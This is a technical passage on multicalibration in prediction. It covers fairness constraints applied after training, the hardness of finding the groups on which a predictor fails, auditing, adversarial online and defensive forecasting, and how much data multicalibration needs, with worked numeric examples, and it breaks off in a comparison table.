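A lender can use a calibrated score to discriminate by deliberately ignoring relevant information about applicants. Corbett-Davies and Goel describe a bank that scores applicants only by zip code. If black and white applicants in the same zip code default equally often, the scores are calibrated for both races. But if black applicants tend to live in zip codes with high default rates, the bank can reject nearly all of them, including those whose income and credit history make them good risks. This resembles redlining, the illegal practice of denying loans based on neighborhood.

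Withholding information can also favor a group. *Algorithmic decision making and the cost of fairness* (2017) gives an example in which black defendants are sorted into risk levels of 10, 20 and 40 percent. If a court assigned all white defendants their average risk of, say, 20 percent, a 30 percent cutoff would detain only black defendants. The paper reports no evidence that organizations have intentionally ignored relevant information when building risk scores.

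Multicalibration can detect coarse scores. If C includes applicants with high incomes and good credit histories, the bank's scores will fail the check because they are wrong for that group. This works only if the auditor can see the features that the bank ignored, so a bank that deletes income from its records before the audit can still pass.

### Adding a fairness constraint later

Forecasts and decisions can have different standards, so one can learn an accurate predictor first and then impose a fairness constraint on the decisions. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues suggested this in 2017, giving the correction for equalized odds as an example. Hardt and colleagues had already proved that the true probabilities p* and each person's group are enough to derive the best possible equalized-odds rule. But nobody knows p*, and the method of Hardt and colleagues uses separate cutoffs for disjoint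 groups.

Globus-Harris, Gupta and colleagues (2022), in *Multicalibrated Regression for Downstream Fairness*, solved both problems for constraints such as nearly equal false positive rates. They assign each group g a number λ_g. Let β_g be the share of all people without the outcome who belong to g, and for each person define

$$s(x) = \sum_g \lambda_g\,\big(g(x)-\beta_g\big),$$

where g(x) is 1 for members and 0 for everyone else. The constraint changes the cost of a false positive from 1 to 1 + s(x), while a false negative still costs 1. Saying yes is then worthwhile when p(x) exceeds (1 − p(x))(1 + s(x)). If 2 + s(x) is positive, this means

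$$p(x) > \frac{1+s(x)}{2+s(x)}.$$

With no constraint, every λ_g is zero and the cutoff is 1/2. Suppose instead there are two overlapping groups, A and B, with λ_A = 0.5, λ_B = 0.2 and both β values equal to 0.5. The cutoff is then about 0.57 for people in both groups, 0.53 for those only in A, 0.46 for those only in B and 0.39 for those in neither. The two λ values determine all four cutoffs, and with k groups, k values determine the cutoffs for up to 2^k combinations of group membership. An algorithm can find these values from data that doesn't include outcomes.

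For the accuracy guarantee, the predictor must be multicalibrated on the groups, on the classifiers in a comparison class H, on the intersections of those classifiers with the groups, and on the sets that the cutoffs define. If its multicalibration error is at most α, the final rule's error rate is at most 5α + 4√α above that of the best classifier in H that meets the constraint. With α = 0.0001, the difference is at most about 4 percentage points. The rule's false positive rates also come close to meeting the constraint, though less precisely for small groups.

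Globus-Harris and colleagues tested the method on Pennsylvania census data, with overlapping groups defined by race and gender. They applied it to boosted trees that they had not multicalibrated. They capped the size-weighted gap in false positive rates at 0.01, and the resulting rule had a gap of 0.0098 and an error rate of 19.9 percent. They conclude that even someone who wants equal error rates shouldn't necessarily train for them. A multicalibrated predictor keeps the information needed to tighten, relax or replace the constraint later, which a classifier trained for one constraint may have discarded.

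*Omnipredictors for Constrained Optimization* (Hu, Livni-Navon and colleagues, 2022) independently covered a wider range of goals, including budgets, statistical parity, equal opportunity and equalized odds. A hospital with few vaccine doses can't decide on each patient separately, because giving a dose to one patient leaves fewer for the others. Hu and colleagues therefore solve the whole allocation problem as if p gave the true probabilities. For many common goals and constraints, the solution is nearly as good as the best rule in a comparison class if, within each group, p is calibrated and is multiaccurate on that class. More general convex goals require multicalibration within each group. The groups must be disjoint, so overlapping groups have to be split into their intersections, and there can be exponentially many of these.

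Even under a fairness constraint, the decision maker's goal matters. Hu and colleagues give the example of a lender that must meet a fairness constraint but counts it as a loss whenever a member of the protected group repays a loan. This lender has an incentive to approve the members of that group who are most likely to default. They show that goals with a natural monotonicity property avoid this and favor rules that never prefer a less qualified applicant to a more qualified one from the same group.

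## How hard is it to find the groups on which a predictor fails?

The 2017 algorithm needs a limited number of corrections, but before each one it has to find a group and an interval of predictions where the average prediction is wrong. If it checks the groups in C one at a time, its running time grows in proportion to the number of groups. This search is manageable for the 77,520 groups defined by four of 20 yes-or-no features. With 300 features and groups defined by ten of them, there are about 1.4 × 10²¹ groups. The amount of data needed grows with the logarithm of the number of groups, so it increases only about fourfold, but the search takes more than 10¹⁶ times as long.

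A faster algorithm can't check every group to find one on which the predictor fails. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues proved that finding such a group is, up to polynomial factors, as hard as weak agnostic learning, a well-known problem in learning theory.

### From a learner to a multicalibrated predictor

Suppose each person has a label between −1 and 1, and let c(x) be 1 for members of a group and −1 for everyone else. The correlation between the group and the labels is the average of c(x) times the label. A (ρ, τ)-weak agnostic learner for a collection of groups C receives labeled samples. Whenever some group in C has a correlation above ρ, the learner returns a function h, with values between −1 and 1, whose correlation with the labels is above τ. The function h doesn't have to describe a group in C. The learner is called weak because τ may be much smaller than ρ, and agnostic because the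 labels can be generated in any way.

To search for violations with such a learner, we take everyone whose prediction lies in one interval and first make sure their average prediction is right. We then label each of them (Y − p)/2 and label everyone else 0. Suppose a fifth of all patients receive the prediction 0.3, and half of them belong to a group S. In S, 40 percent develop sepsis. In the other half, 20 percent do. The labels average 0.05 in S and −0.05 in the other half. Since c is −1 outside S, each half adds 0.1 × 0.05 to the correlation, for a total of 0.01. In general, if the members of S in the interval make up a share m of the population and their predictions are too low by δ on average, the correlation is mδ. To find groups whose predictions are too high, we run the learner again with the signs of the labels reversed.

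Even if h doesn't describe a group in C, we can use it to correct the predictor. Adding 2τ·h(x) to the predictions in the interval lowers the squared error by at least 4τ², so the number of corrections is at most a constant times 1/τ². If the learner finds nothing in any interval with either sign, no large violation remains. With a learner that runs in time T, we can therefore build an α-multicalibrated predictor in time T multiplied by a polynomial in 1/α, 1/λ and 1/γ, where λ is the interval width and γ is the smallest group share.

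The learner has to detect very weak correlations. The 2017 proof requires its detection threshold, ρ, to be at most α²λγ/2, which is 0.00005 when α, λ and γ are all 0.1. In their 2025 work on global calibration, Casacuberta and colleagues showed that a learner that detects only correlations above ρ can't, in general, be used to reduce the multiaccuracy error below ρ/2. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, there is also no general way to turn it into a learner that detects weaker correlations.

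### From a multicalibrated predictor to a learner

One might hope to achieve multicalibration by some route that avoids agnostic learning. The converse result rules this out, because a multicalibrated predictor is itself a learner. Write the outcome as 2Y − 1, so that it is 1 or −1, and let s be 1 when p is at least 1/2 and −1 otherwise. If p is exactly multicalibrated on C and on the whole population, then for every c in C

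$$\mathbb{E}[c\,(2Y-1)] = \mathbb{E}[c\,(2p-1)] \le \mathbb{E}\,|2p-1| = \mathbb{E}[s\,(2Y-1)].$$

The first equality holds because the average prediction equals the average outcome both in the group and in the whole population, and therefore also outside the group. The inequality holds because the absolute value of c is at most 1. The last equality follows from calibration: among people who receive the prediction v, the average of 2Y − 1 is 2v − 1, and s has the same sign. So if some group correlates with the outcomes, the rule that predicts Y = 1 whenever p is at least 1/2 correlates with them at least as strongly.

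The proof by Hébert-Johnson and colleagues also covers approximate calibration and groups too small to be protected. If some group has a correlation above ρ, the proof guarantees a correlation of at least the smaller of ρ/4 − 4α and ρ − 2γ. That is enough for weak learning, so any fast algorithm for multicalibration would also be a fast weak agnostic learner.

### Why the worst case is slow

Agnostic learning is hard, and cryptography helps to explain why. A pseudorandom function is easy to compute for anyone who has its secret key, but looks random to everyone else. Suppose C contains one group for each n-bit key, so |C| = 2ⁿ, and one of these functions determines all the outcomes. Membership in the group for that function's key then predicts every outcome perfectly, so a weak agnostic learner must return something that correlates with the outcomes of new people. Nothing can do that for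 truly random outcomes, so the learner could be used to distinguish the function from a random one, which would break the cryptography.

If breaking the function takes time 2^(tn) for some constant t > 0, then every algorithm for learning a multicalibrated predictor needs time at least proportional to |C|^t in the worst case. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues state this bound under cryptographic assumptions. A weaker assumption, that no polynomial-time algorithm can break the function, still rules out learning in time polynomial in log |C|.

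These bounds apply to algorithms that must work for every p* and every C. If p* is simple enough to learn directly, a predictor close to it is multicalibrated on any C without a search. Some classes are also easy to search. If each group consists of everyone above some age, we can sort the patients by age and find the worst group in a single pass by keeping a running total of the errors. For richer classes, methods such as LSBoost and MCGrad search with regressions or small trees, which are fast and often find violations but can find nothing even when a group with large errors exists.

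### How much weaker conditions achieve

The chain of equalities above needs only correct group averages and overall calibration, so calibrated multiaccuracy is enough. Casacuberta and colleagues therefore get strong agnostic learning from this condition, that is, a correlation almost as high as that of the best function in C. The condition takes little computation to achieve, but it doesn't replace multicalibration for every purpose. For example, it doesn't guarantee good performance against a competitor that can use a different function from C for each predicted value.

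Multiaccuracy is much weaker without calibration. Casacuberta, Gopalan and colleagues (2026) give an example in *Agnostic Learning by Imitating* that works with as few as three features. Suppose the features are independent, each is present in half of patients, and the outcome is 1 exactly when the third feature is present. C contains the functions that depend only on how many features a patient has. One of them predicts 1 for patients with at least two features and 0 for the others. It is right 75 percent of the time, so its correlation with the outcome is 1/2.

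Suppose a predictor gives 1 to patients with the first feature and 0 to the rest. Any function of how many features a patient has treats the first and third features alike, so this predictor is perfectly multiaccurate. But the first feature carries no information about the third, so no transformation of the predictions correlates with the outcome. Recalibrating doesn't help, because it gives everyone 1/2, which is no longer multiaccurate. A predictor that gives k/3 to patients with k features is both multiaccurate and calibrated, and thresholding it at 1/2 gives the rule that is right 75 percent of the time.

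A correlation of 1/2 is exactly where the guarantee from multiaccuracy runs out. Casacuberta and colleagues show that if the best function in C has correlation a, a multiaccurate predictor achieves at least 2a − 1. For a function c with correlation a, the averages of c(2Y − 1) and c(2p − 1) both equal a, so

$$2a \le \mathbb{E}\,\big|(2Y-1)+(2p-1)\big| = 1+\mathbb{E}[(2Y-1)(2p-1)].$$

The rescaled predictor 2p − 1 has a correlation of at least 0.6 when a = 0.8, but the guaranteed minimum is zero when a = 0.5. The same failure occurs for every class that pseudorandom functions can fool.

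### Learning from many multiaccurate predictors

*Agnostic Learning by Imitating* shows that a procedure for producing multiaccurate predictors on demand is useful for learning, even though a single multiaccurate predictor may be useless. This procedure, called a multiaccuracy oracle, receives samples with any labels and returns a predictor that is multiaccurate for those labels. The feature distribution is known and the same in every call, but the labels can change and may depend on earlier answers.

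The algorithm first uses the oracle to get multiaccuracy within a chosen part of the population. It keeps the real labels in that part and replaces all others with random labels drawn from the oracle's previous answer. After several rounds, it averages the answers. The artificial labels contribute only the difference between one answer and the next, and these differences almost cancel in the sum.

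Casacuberta and colleagues use the term "conditional multiaccuracy call" for repeating this on every level set of some function. To build a multicalibrated predictor, the algorithm averages the answers so far, splits the population by the value of that average, and requests a new predictor that is multiaccurate within each part. In the example with three features, the oracle could answer the first two calls with the first and second features, which are both useless. For the third call, the algorithm splits patients by the average of those answers. Everyone in a part then has the same number of features among the first two, so the total determines whether the third is present. The functions in C can now detect the third feature, and the oracle must return the outcome itself.

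Agnostic learning to within ε takes O(1/ε²) conditional calls, or O(1/ε⁵) ordinary calls to an oracle whose multiaccuracy error is of order ε². The algorithm for agnostic learning pushes the average towards a yes-or-no answer before splitting the population. Swap multicalibration takes O(1/ε³) conditional calls and gives a randomized predictor. Each conditional call requires O(1/ε⁵) ordinary calls with an error of order ε³, for a total of O(1/ε⁸) ordinary calls. In the other direction, O(1/ε²) calls to an agnostic learner were already known to give multiaccuracy.

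These numbers are large but polynomial, so lower bounds for agnostic learning also apply to multiaccuracy. A developer who settles for multiaccuracy may save a lot of computing time, but in the worst case still faces the same hard search through C.

### What oracle access costs in data

Suppose an ERM oracle solves the search problem by taking a weighted list of people and returning the function in C that best fits the weights. Okoroafor (2026), in *The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration with an ERM Oracle*, asks whether using C only through such an oracle requires more data than going through the functions in C one by one. Each function is 1 on a group and −1 outside it. Using −1 instead of 0 changes the multicalibration error by at most a constant factor if C includes the whole population.

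The answer depends on the VC dimension d of the class, which is the largest number of people that its groups can divide into members and nonmembers in every possible way. The groups of people above some age have d = 1, because any such group that contains the younger of two people also contains the older. For a finite class C, d is at most log₂|C|, so it is at most 16 for the 77,520 groups.

Okoroafor gives an algorithm that reaches a multicalibration error of ε with about d/ε³ samples and d/ε⁶ oracle calls, ignoring logarithmic factors. Earlier algorithms of this kind needed about ε⁻⁷ samples or more. A learner that can enumerate the class needs only about ε⁻³ + d/ε² samples. With ε = 0.1 and d = 100, enumeration reduces the number of samples from 100,000 to 11,000, ignoring constants and logarithms.

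The difference comes from the absolute values in the multicalibration error. For one function, the sum of absolute errors over the predicted values equals the largest total we can get by giving each error a plus or minus sign. Once the signs are fixed, finding the worst function is an ordinary ERM problem, but m predicted values have 2^m sign patterns. Okoroafor replaces them with fewer than 4m patterns taken from a Hadamard matrix, a table of plus and minus ones whose columns are orthogonal. For 16 predicted values, this reduces the number of patterns from 65,536 to 32.

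However, these patterns can underestimate the error by a factor of up to √m, so the sampling error has to be √m times smaller, which takes m times as many samples. Since m is about 1/ε, the d/ε² term becomes d/ε³. Trying every sign pattern avoids the extra samples but takes a number of calls exponential in 1/ε.

Using the oracle more cleverly does not remove this sample requirement in general. When d is between about 1/ε and some fixed power of 1/ε, every learner that makes polynomially many ERM calls needs about d/ε³ samples, even if its other computations are unlimited. In the proof, each of about d/ε inputs has a hidden plus or minus sign that moves the true probability slightly up or down. A few functions in C would reveal these signs, but C also contains an enormous number of random functions. If the learner submits weights without knowing the signs, some random function fits them at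 least as well as the revealing functions do, and the oracle returns that random function instead. The learner therefore has to estimate the signs from data, which takes about 1/ε² samples per sign.

The theorem limits what a learner can find out through the oracle. The hard classes depend on the hidden signs, so a written description of the class would reveal the signs, and the theorem doesn't show that multicalibration is hard for any class we can write down. It also doesn't settle the case where d is much smaller than 1/ε. For swap multicalibration, about d/ε³ samples are necessary even for learners that can enumerate the class.

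### Checking someone else's predictor

A regulator, or a hospital buying a predictor, instead needs to estimate the error of a finished predictor from a sample of outcomes. Swap error, the stronger notion, is easier to estimate than ordinary error. It allows a different worst function for each predicted value, so an auditor can solve a separate ERM problem for each value. Ordinary error uses one function for all values, so the auditor has to find that function and the sign of the error at each value together.

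Okoroafor proves that for some classes this joint search is NP-hard, even to approximate within a certain constant factor and even when ERM runs in linear time. The proof encodes the problem of splitting a network's points into two sets with as many links as possible between them. Each point becomes a predicted value, each link becomes three inputs, and the choice of signs corresponds to a split. An efficient way to estimate the multicalibration error would therefore solve a problem that computer scientists believe has no efficient solution.

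An auditor with a fast ERM procedure has these options, with logarithmic factors left out:

| Quantity estimated | ERM calls | Samples |
|---|---|---|
| Swap error, to within ε | 2m | md/ε² |
| Ordinary error, to within ε | 2^m | (d + m)/ε² |
| Ordinary error, to within a factor of √m and an added ε | Fewer than 4m | d/ε² |

If the swap error is low, the ordinary error is low too, because it can't be higher than the swap error. A high swap error is harder to interpret, because it can be as much as m times the ordinary error. The Hadamard patterns narrow the range by giving a lower bound on the ordinary error. If that bound is 0.01 for 16 predicted values, the ordinary error is between 0.01 and 0.04, sampling error aside. The auditor can also find the single worst combination of a function and a predicted value with 2m calls. The search is hard only when each function's errors have to be added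 up across all the values.

A regulator can avoid the problem by setting the limit on the swap error, or by requiring predictors to use few distinct values. With ten values there are only 1,024 sign patterns, so an auditor can try them all. Neither rule helps if C is so rich that ERM is infeasible, because the auditor then has to rely on the same imperfect searches as the developer.

For some classes, producing a multicalibrated predictor is easier than measuring the error of one that someone else produced. The developer doesn't need to measure the error, because the training procedure guarantees that it is small. An auditor who sees only the finished predictor lacks this guarantee and may be unable to confirm in any reasonable time that the error is small, even when it is.

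## Can forecasts be multicalibrated when nothing is assumed about the outcomes?

The batch algorithms guarantee multicalibration only for new people from the distribution that supplied the sample. A hospital early in a pandemic has no fixed distribution to sample. *Online Multivalid Learning* (Gupta, Jung and colleagues, 2021) points out that such a hospital has to start forecasting before it has much data, while the disease spreads to new populations and patients' chances change as doctors learn to treat it. A forecaster can still achieve multicalibration, even if an adversary picks every outcome to make the forecasts look bad. But the forecaster must know the groups in advance and, for exact calibration, must be able to randomize.

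### The online game

Huang, Morgenstern and colleagues (2026), in *Instance-Adaptive Online Multicalibration*, describe the game in its current form. Each round t has four steps:

1. The features x_t of a new patient appear.
2. The forecaster announces a set of possible forecasts and the probability of using each one.
3. The forecaster privately draws the forecast p_t with those probabilities.
4. The adversary chooses the outcome y_t, knowing everything except the result of the draw.

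The outcomes may follow no pattern at all, so there may be no fixed p* to learn. The multicalibration error therefore compares the forecasts with what actually happened over T rounds:

$$\max_{c \in C}\ \frac{1}{T}\sum_v \Big|\sum_{t:\,p_t=v} c(x_t)\,(y_t-v)\Big|.$$

Without the private draw, the adversary can prevent calibration by making the outcome 1 whenever the forecast is below 1/2, and 0 otherwise. Every patient with a forecast of 0.3 then develops sepsis, and no patient with a forecast of 0.6 does. Each forecast value is wrong by at least 1/2, in the same direction every time it is used, so the ECE is at least 1/2 however long the game lasts. *Smooth Calibration, Leaky Forecasts, Finite Recall, and Nash Dynamics* (2022) notes that this can happen whenever someone who controls an event sees the forecast before acting.

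The forecaster can counter the adversary by choosing randomly between two neighboring values. Suppose the forecast is 0.49 or 0.51, each with probability 1/2, and the adversary doesn't know which one a patient got. If half the outcomes are 1, then about half the patients given each forecast will have outcome 1, and both forecasts are off by only about 0.01. If the adversary makes most outcomes 1, both forecasts are too low, but the forecaster can see this from past outcomes and move to higher values.

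Foster and Vohra (1998), in *Asymptotic Calibration*, proved that a forecaster who randomizes can get as close to calibration as desired on any sequence of outcomes. According to Hart (2022), in *Calibrated Forecasts*, several journals had rejected the paper without review because the result "cannot be true". The paper was published seven years after it first appeared as a technical report.

### Why the forecaster can safely go first

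Hart found a short proof in 1995. It first reverses the order of play, so that the adversary must reveal the probability of outcome 1 in each round before the forecaster predicts. The forecaster can then announce that probability, rounded to the nearest of ten values, 0.05, 0.15 and so on up to 0.95. Rounding adds at most 0.05 to the ECE. Chance differences between the outcomes at each value and their probabilities add to it too, but Hart shows that after 1,000 rounds they add at most another 0.05 on average, so the expected ECE is at most 0.1. In general, an error of 1/N takes N³ rounds. *Optimal Lower Bounds for Online Multicalibration* (2026) proves that this rate is the best possible for multicalibration, up to logarithmic factors.

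In the real game, the forecaster has to commit first. Von Neumann's minimax theorem shows that this makes no difference if both players have finitely many options and may randomize. If the forecaster has a good reply to every strategy of the adversary, then a single strategy achieves the same guarantee against all of them. Hart remarks that this step is invalid in ordinary logic, since every child has a mother but no one is the mother of all children. The theorem justifies the step here because there are only ten forecasts, two outcomes and a fixed number of rounds.

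The argument extends to groups because the honest forecast, like p* in the batch setting, has no expected bias on any group, apart from rounding error.

However, the proof doesn't give the forecaster a strategy to follow. A strategy for the whole game must specify what to do after every possible history, and before the last of 1,000 rounds there are 20⁹⁹⁹ histories, even counting only forecasts and outcomes.

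### From existence to an algorithm

Gupta and colleagues apply the minimax theorem to one round at a time, following a 1999 proof by Fudenberg and Levine for ordinary calibration. To do this, they need a single number that keeps track of all the errors so far. They sort the forecasts into n buckets. Let V_{c,i} be the sum of y − p over all past rounds in which the patient belonged to group c and the forecast fell in bucket i. The number they track is

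$$L=\sum_{c,\,i}\left(e^{\eta V_{c,i}}+e^{-\eta V_{c,i}}\right),$$

where η is a small positive constant. The sum has one term for every combination of a group, a bucket and a sign of the error. The exponentials give the largest errors the most weight, and no V_{c,i} can be larger in size than (ln L)/η.

Now a patient with features x arrives. If the forecast p lies in bucket i and the outcome is y, L rises by at most

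$$\eta\,(y-p)\,W_i(x)+2\eta^2L,\qquad W_i(x)=\sum_{c:\,x\in c}\left(e^{\eta V_{c,i}}-e^{-\eta V_{c,i}}\right).$$

The weight W_i(x) is positive if past forecasts in bucket i were mostly too low for this patient's groups, and negative if they were mostly too high. If the forecaster knew the adversary's probability q and used it as the forecast, the first term would average zero whatever the weights were. By the minimax theorem, the forecaster can choose randomly among forecasts in a way that keeps that term's average at most slightly above zero, even without knowing q.

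The expected value of L therefore grows by a factor of at most about 1 + 2η² per round. It starts at 2|C|n, because every V_{c,i} is zero. With the best choice of η, the largest error after T rounds, as a share of all rounds, is on average at most about

$$2\sqrt{\frac{2\ln(2|C|n)}{T}}.$$

For the 77,520 groups defined by four of 20 features, with ten buckets and a million patients, the bound is 0.011. It applies to the error for each combination of a group and a bucket, so one group's errors could add up to 0.11 over all ten buckets.

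The mixture is easy to find. If the weights are positive in every bucket, the forecaster announces 1, and if they are all negative, 0. Otherwise there are two neighboring buckets where the weight changes sign or is zero, and the forecaster mixes two values on either side of the boundary between them. Suppose the weight is 3 in the bucket just below 0.5 and −1 in the bucket that starts at 0.5. The forecaster announces 0.499 with probability 1/4 and 0.5 with probability 3/4, so that the average weight is zero. If the outcome is 1, the average of (y − p)W is

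$$0.25\times 0.501\times 3-0.75\times 0.5\times 1=0.00075.$$

It is also 0.00075 if the outcome is 0, so the adversary gains nothing by choosing one outcome over the other. We can make this number as small as we like by moving the two values closer together.

The algorithm never has to write down a rule for all possible patients, because it adds up the terms for each patient's groups only when that patient arrives. There are 4,845 such groups in this example. For very large classes, even computing this sum can take too long.

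Lehrer in 2001 and Sandroni and colleagues in 2003 proved that forecasts can be calibrated on many subsequences at once, before the term "multicalibration" existed. Gupta and colleagues note that this work mostly showed that suitable strategies exist, without showing how to compute them or how fast the error shrinks.

### Forecasting by correcting past errors

Vovk, Takemura and Shafer (2005), in *Defensive Forecasting*, found a method that needs no randomization if the tests are continuous, meaning that a tiny change in the forecast changes a test's weight only slightly. They imagine a Skeptic who bets against the forecaster. Before each forecast, the Skeptic announces a continuous function S, which gives the size of the bet for every possible forecast p. The Skeptic then gains S(p)(y − p), so a positive S(p) is a bet that the outcome will be 1. The forecaster replies as follows:

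- If S(p) = 0 for some p, announce that p. The Skeptic gains nothing.
- If S is positive everywhere, announce 1. Since y − 1 is never positive, the Skeptic can't gain.
- If S is negative everywhere, announce 0. Since y is never negative, the Skeptic can't gain.

A continuous function can't change sign without passing through zero, so these cases cover every possibility. The Skeptic never makes money, even if the adversary sees the forecast before choosing the outcome.

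Perdomo and Recht (2025), in *In Defense of Defensive Forecasting*, give an elementary version. Each test j has a weight φ_j(x, p) that is continuous in p. Let R_j be the sum of φ_j(x, p)(y − p) over past rounds, which is the total error on that test. For a new patient with features x, the forecaster uses

$$S(p)=\sum_j \varphi_j(x,p)\,R_j$$

and announces a p at which S is zero, or 1 or 0 if there is none. After the outcome, the sum of the squares of the R_j changes by

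$$2\,(y-p)\,S(p)+(y-p)^2\sum_j\varphi_j(x,p)^2.$$

The choice of p ensures that the first term is never positive. If the sum of the φ_j² never exceeds M², the sum of squares is at most M²T after T rounds. The average error on every test is therefore at most M/√T.

For example, there might be two groups, everyone and women, each with two tests that weight errors by 1 − p and p, where p is the forecast. The weight 1 − p gives more weight to the errors of low forecasts, and p to those of high ones. S is then a straight line between S(0) and S(1). For a man, S(0) is the total error of past forecasts for everyone, weighted by 1 − p, and S(1) is the same total weighted by p. For a woman, S(0) and S(1) also include the corresponding totals for women.

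| Round | Patient | S(0) | S(1) | Forecast | Outcome | Error, y − p |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Woman | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 2 | Man | 0.25 | 0.25 | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| 3 | Woman | 0.5 | −0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 4 | Woman | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | −1 |

In round 1 there are no past errors, so any forecast will do, and we choose 0.5. The patient develops sepsis. The error is 0.5, and half of it goes to each weight, which adds 0.25 to all four totals. In round 2, S is 0.25 everywhere, so the forecast is 1. The man stays well, and his error of −1 lowers the high-forecast total for everyone from 0.25 to −0.75. For the woman in round 3, S(0) is 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.5 and S(1) is −0.75 + 0.25 = −0.5, so the line crosses zero at 0.5, and that is the forecast. She develops sepsis, which raises all four totals by 0.25. In round 4 the patient is a woman, and the line runs from 1 to 0, so the forecast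 is 1. She stays well. The next forecast would be 1/3 for a woman and 1/4 for a man.

The first few forecasts jump around, but after 20,000 patients the average error on each of the four tests is at most 0.01, whatever the outcomes, because the squares of the weights add up to at most 2. Together, these tests amount to degree-2 multicalibration on both groups. To get closer to full multicalibration, we can use more weights, each concentrated on a narrower range of forecasts.

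Vovk and colleagues tested a version with narrow, bell-shaped weights on simulated data. On 1,000 fair coin flips, its forecasts nearly matched those of a standard rule based on the frequency of 1s so far. The forecasts fell fairly quickly during the next 1,000 outcomes, which were all 0s. They rose again during a final run of 1,000 1s, but paused near 0.5 on the way up.

### Which tests the forecaster can pass

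Forecasts can pass a weak set of tests and still be bad. If the only test is the overall average error, Perdomo and Recht's method forecasts 0 in the first round and then repeats the previous outcome. When the outcomes alternate between 1 and 0, starting with 1, every forecast is as wrong as it can be, but the errors cancel and their average over T rounds is at most 1/T. Adding a test for the group of rounds that follow an outcome of 1 would detect these errors.

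Defensive forecasting works for any list of tests whose weights depend on the features and vary continuously with the forecast. It also works for all weighted sums of those tests, with an error bound that grows with the size of the coefficients. The method needs only the sum of φ_j(x, p)φ_j(x′, p′) over all j, so the list can be infinite if a formula gives this sum directly. Perdomo and Recht use such a formula, due to Vovk, to test every function of the forecast that changes no faster than the forecast does.

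A forecaster who doesn't randomize can pass continuous tests even against an adversary who makes the outcome 1 exactly when the forecast is below 1/2. Vovk and colleagues show that the forecasts approach 1/2 in this case. Forecasts just below 1/2 are too low and those at or just above it are too high, but continuous tests give them almost the same weight, so the errors cancel. Under exact calibration, errors are measured separately for each forecast value, so they don't cancel and remain large.

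The forecaster can achieve calibration in that stricter sense by randomly rounding each forecast to a neighboring point on a grid. With a grid of multiples of 0.05, a forecast of 0.89 becomes 0.90 with probability 0.8 and 0.85 with probability 0.2. The probability of announcing 0.90 changes continuously with the original forecast, so it can be the weight in a test. If the original forecasts pass that test, the forecasts announced as 0.90 are nearly calibrated, as long as the adversary can't see the rounding in advance.

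The forecaster also has to know each test before making the forecast. Gupta and colleagues' algorithm needs the whole class C at the start. Vovk and colleagues let the Skeptic choose a new bet every round, as long as the Skeptic announces it before the forecast. As with Dawid's selections of days, a test may use the features, the past record and the forecast itself, but not the coming outcome. Recht (2026), in *The Unholy Methods of Soothsayers*, argues that the method works only because the evaluation rules are set before the forecasts, and concludes that a good forecasting record doesn't prove understanding.

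## How much data does multicalibration need?

Calibration alone takes little data. A hospital can predict the average outcome in its sample for every patient, and with n outcomes that average is typically within 1/(2√n) of the true one. An ECE of 0.01 therefore takes about 2,500 outcomes, and the required sample grows as ε⁻², where ε is the permitted error. *The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration* proves that about ε⁻³ samples are necessary and sufficient for multicalibration, up to logarithmic factors. Halving the permitted error takes four times as much data for calibration and eight times as much for multicalibration.

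The higher rate applies once the number of groups grows as some fixed power of log(1/ε), which is very slow. With a fixed number k of groups, the hospital can predict the average outcome in each of the 2^k cells that the groups define, which takes about 2^k/ε² samples. This is fewer than ε⁻³ only while 2^k is smaller than 1/ε, which at ε = 0.01 means at most six groups.

### A staircase of true probabilities

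The lower bound comes from a population in which the groups require fine-grained predictions. It has m equally common types of patient, with m close to 1/ε, and the features reveal each patient's type. The true probabilities rise in steps across the types. The learner knows the probability for every odd-numbered type, but doesn't know whether each even-numbered type has the same probability as the type before it or one that is higher by a tiny amount γ.

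With 16 types and probabilities between 1/4 and 3/4, γ is 1/256, or about 0.004. Type 1 has probability 0.250, type 2 has 0.250 or 0.254, type 3 has 0.266, type 4 has 0.266 or 0.270, and so on. This leaves eight unknown yes-or-no facts about the staircase. With m types, there are m/2 such facts, and γ shrinks in proportion to 1/m.

The first step of the proof shows that a multicalibrated predictor must follow the staircase closely. Suppose it predicts 0.27 for patients of many types. This is too high for types low on the staircase and too low for types high on it, and these errors can cancel in the population as a whole. But because the staircase only rises, the error changes sign just once along it. In a group containing exactly the types below that point, the errors all have the same sign and can't cancel. If C contained such a group for every point, small multicalibration error would force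 the predictions to be close to p* on average.

That would take about m groups, but roughly log⁴ m are enough. The construction divides the types into blocks of length 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, so any initial stretch of the staircase is a union of blocks, with at most one of each length. Each block gets a code of plus and minus signs that is almost uncorrelated with the codes of other blocks of the same length. Each position in the code defines two groups, the types with a plus there and the types with a minus. A weighted sum of these groups can pick out any one block almost exactly, and a few such sums can pick out any initial stretch. The average distance between the predictions and p* is therefore at most 6(1 + log₂ m) times the multicalibration error.

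Next, the proof uses an accurate predictor to recover the hidden facts. It uses only a list of staircases, any two of which differ in at least an eighth of those facts. Any two are at least γ/16 apart on average, so if the predictions are within γ/64 of the truth, the staircase on the list nearest to them is the true one. The number of staircases on the list is still exponential in m.

The last step counts the information in the data. Distinguishing a probability of 0.250 from one of 0.254 takes on the order of 1/γ² outcomes, which is proportional to m². The learner has to do this for a constant fraction of the m types, so it needs about m³ outcomes. Fano's inequality, which limits how reliably anyone can identify one of many possibilities from limited information, makes this rigorous. Since m is 1/ε up to a logarithmic factor, the lower bound is ε⁻³ up to logarithmic factors.

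The same count explains the ε^−(k+2) rate that Lu and colleagues found for forecasting k linked statistics, such as the mean, variance and skewness. Their types form a k-dimensional grid with Q points along each side, so there are Q^k hidden facts. Each takes about Q² outcomes to determine, which gives a total of about Q^(k+2) outcomes, and Q is again close to 1/ε.

Multicalibration can require much less data for other groups. If the constant prediction is multicalibrated on C, as in the example where the outcome depends on whether a patient has an odd number of features, estimating one average is enough. The theorem rules out a better guarantee that holds for all populations and groups, but a particular hospital may need fewer than ε⁻³ samples.

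### How the known requirement fell

The first algorithms needed far more data. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues' bound of log|C|/(α^(11/2)γ^(3/2)), where γ is the smallest permitted group share, becomes ε⁻⁷ when both α and γ are about ε. γ has to be that small because the multicalibration error also counts small groups, each of which can contribute up to its share of the population. The table converts the guarantees of several algorithms to the same error measure and leaves out logarithmic factors. The last row is for an online algorithm that Noarov, Ramalingam and colleagues published in 2025.

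| Algorithm | Samples | Extra data to halve the error | Predictor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hébert-Johnson and colleagues, 2017 | ε⁻⁷ | 128 times | Deterministic |
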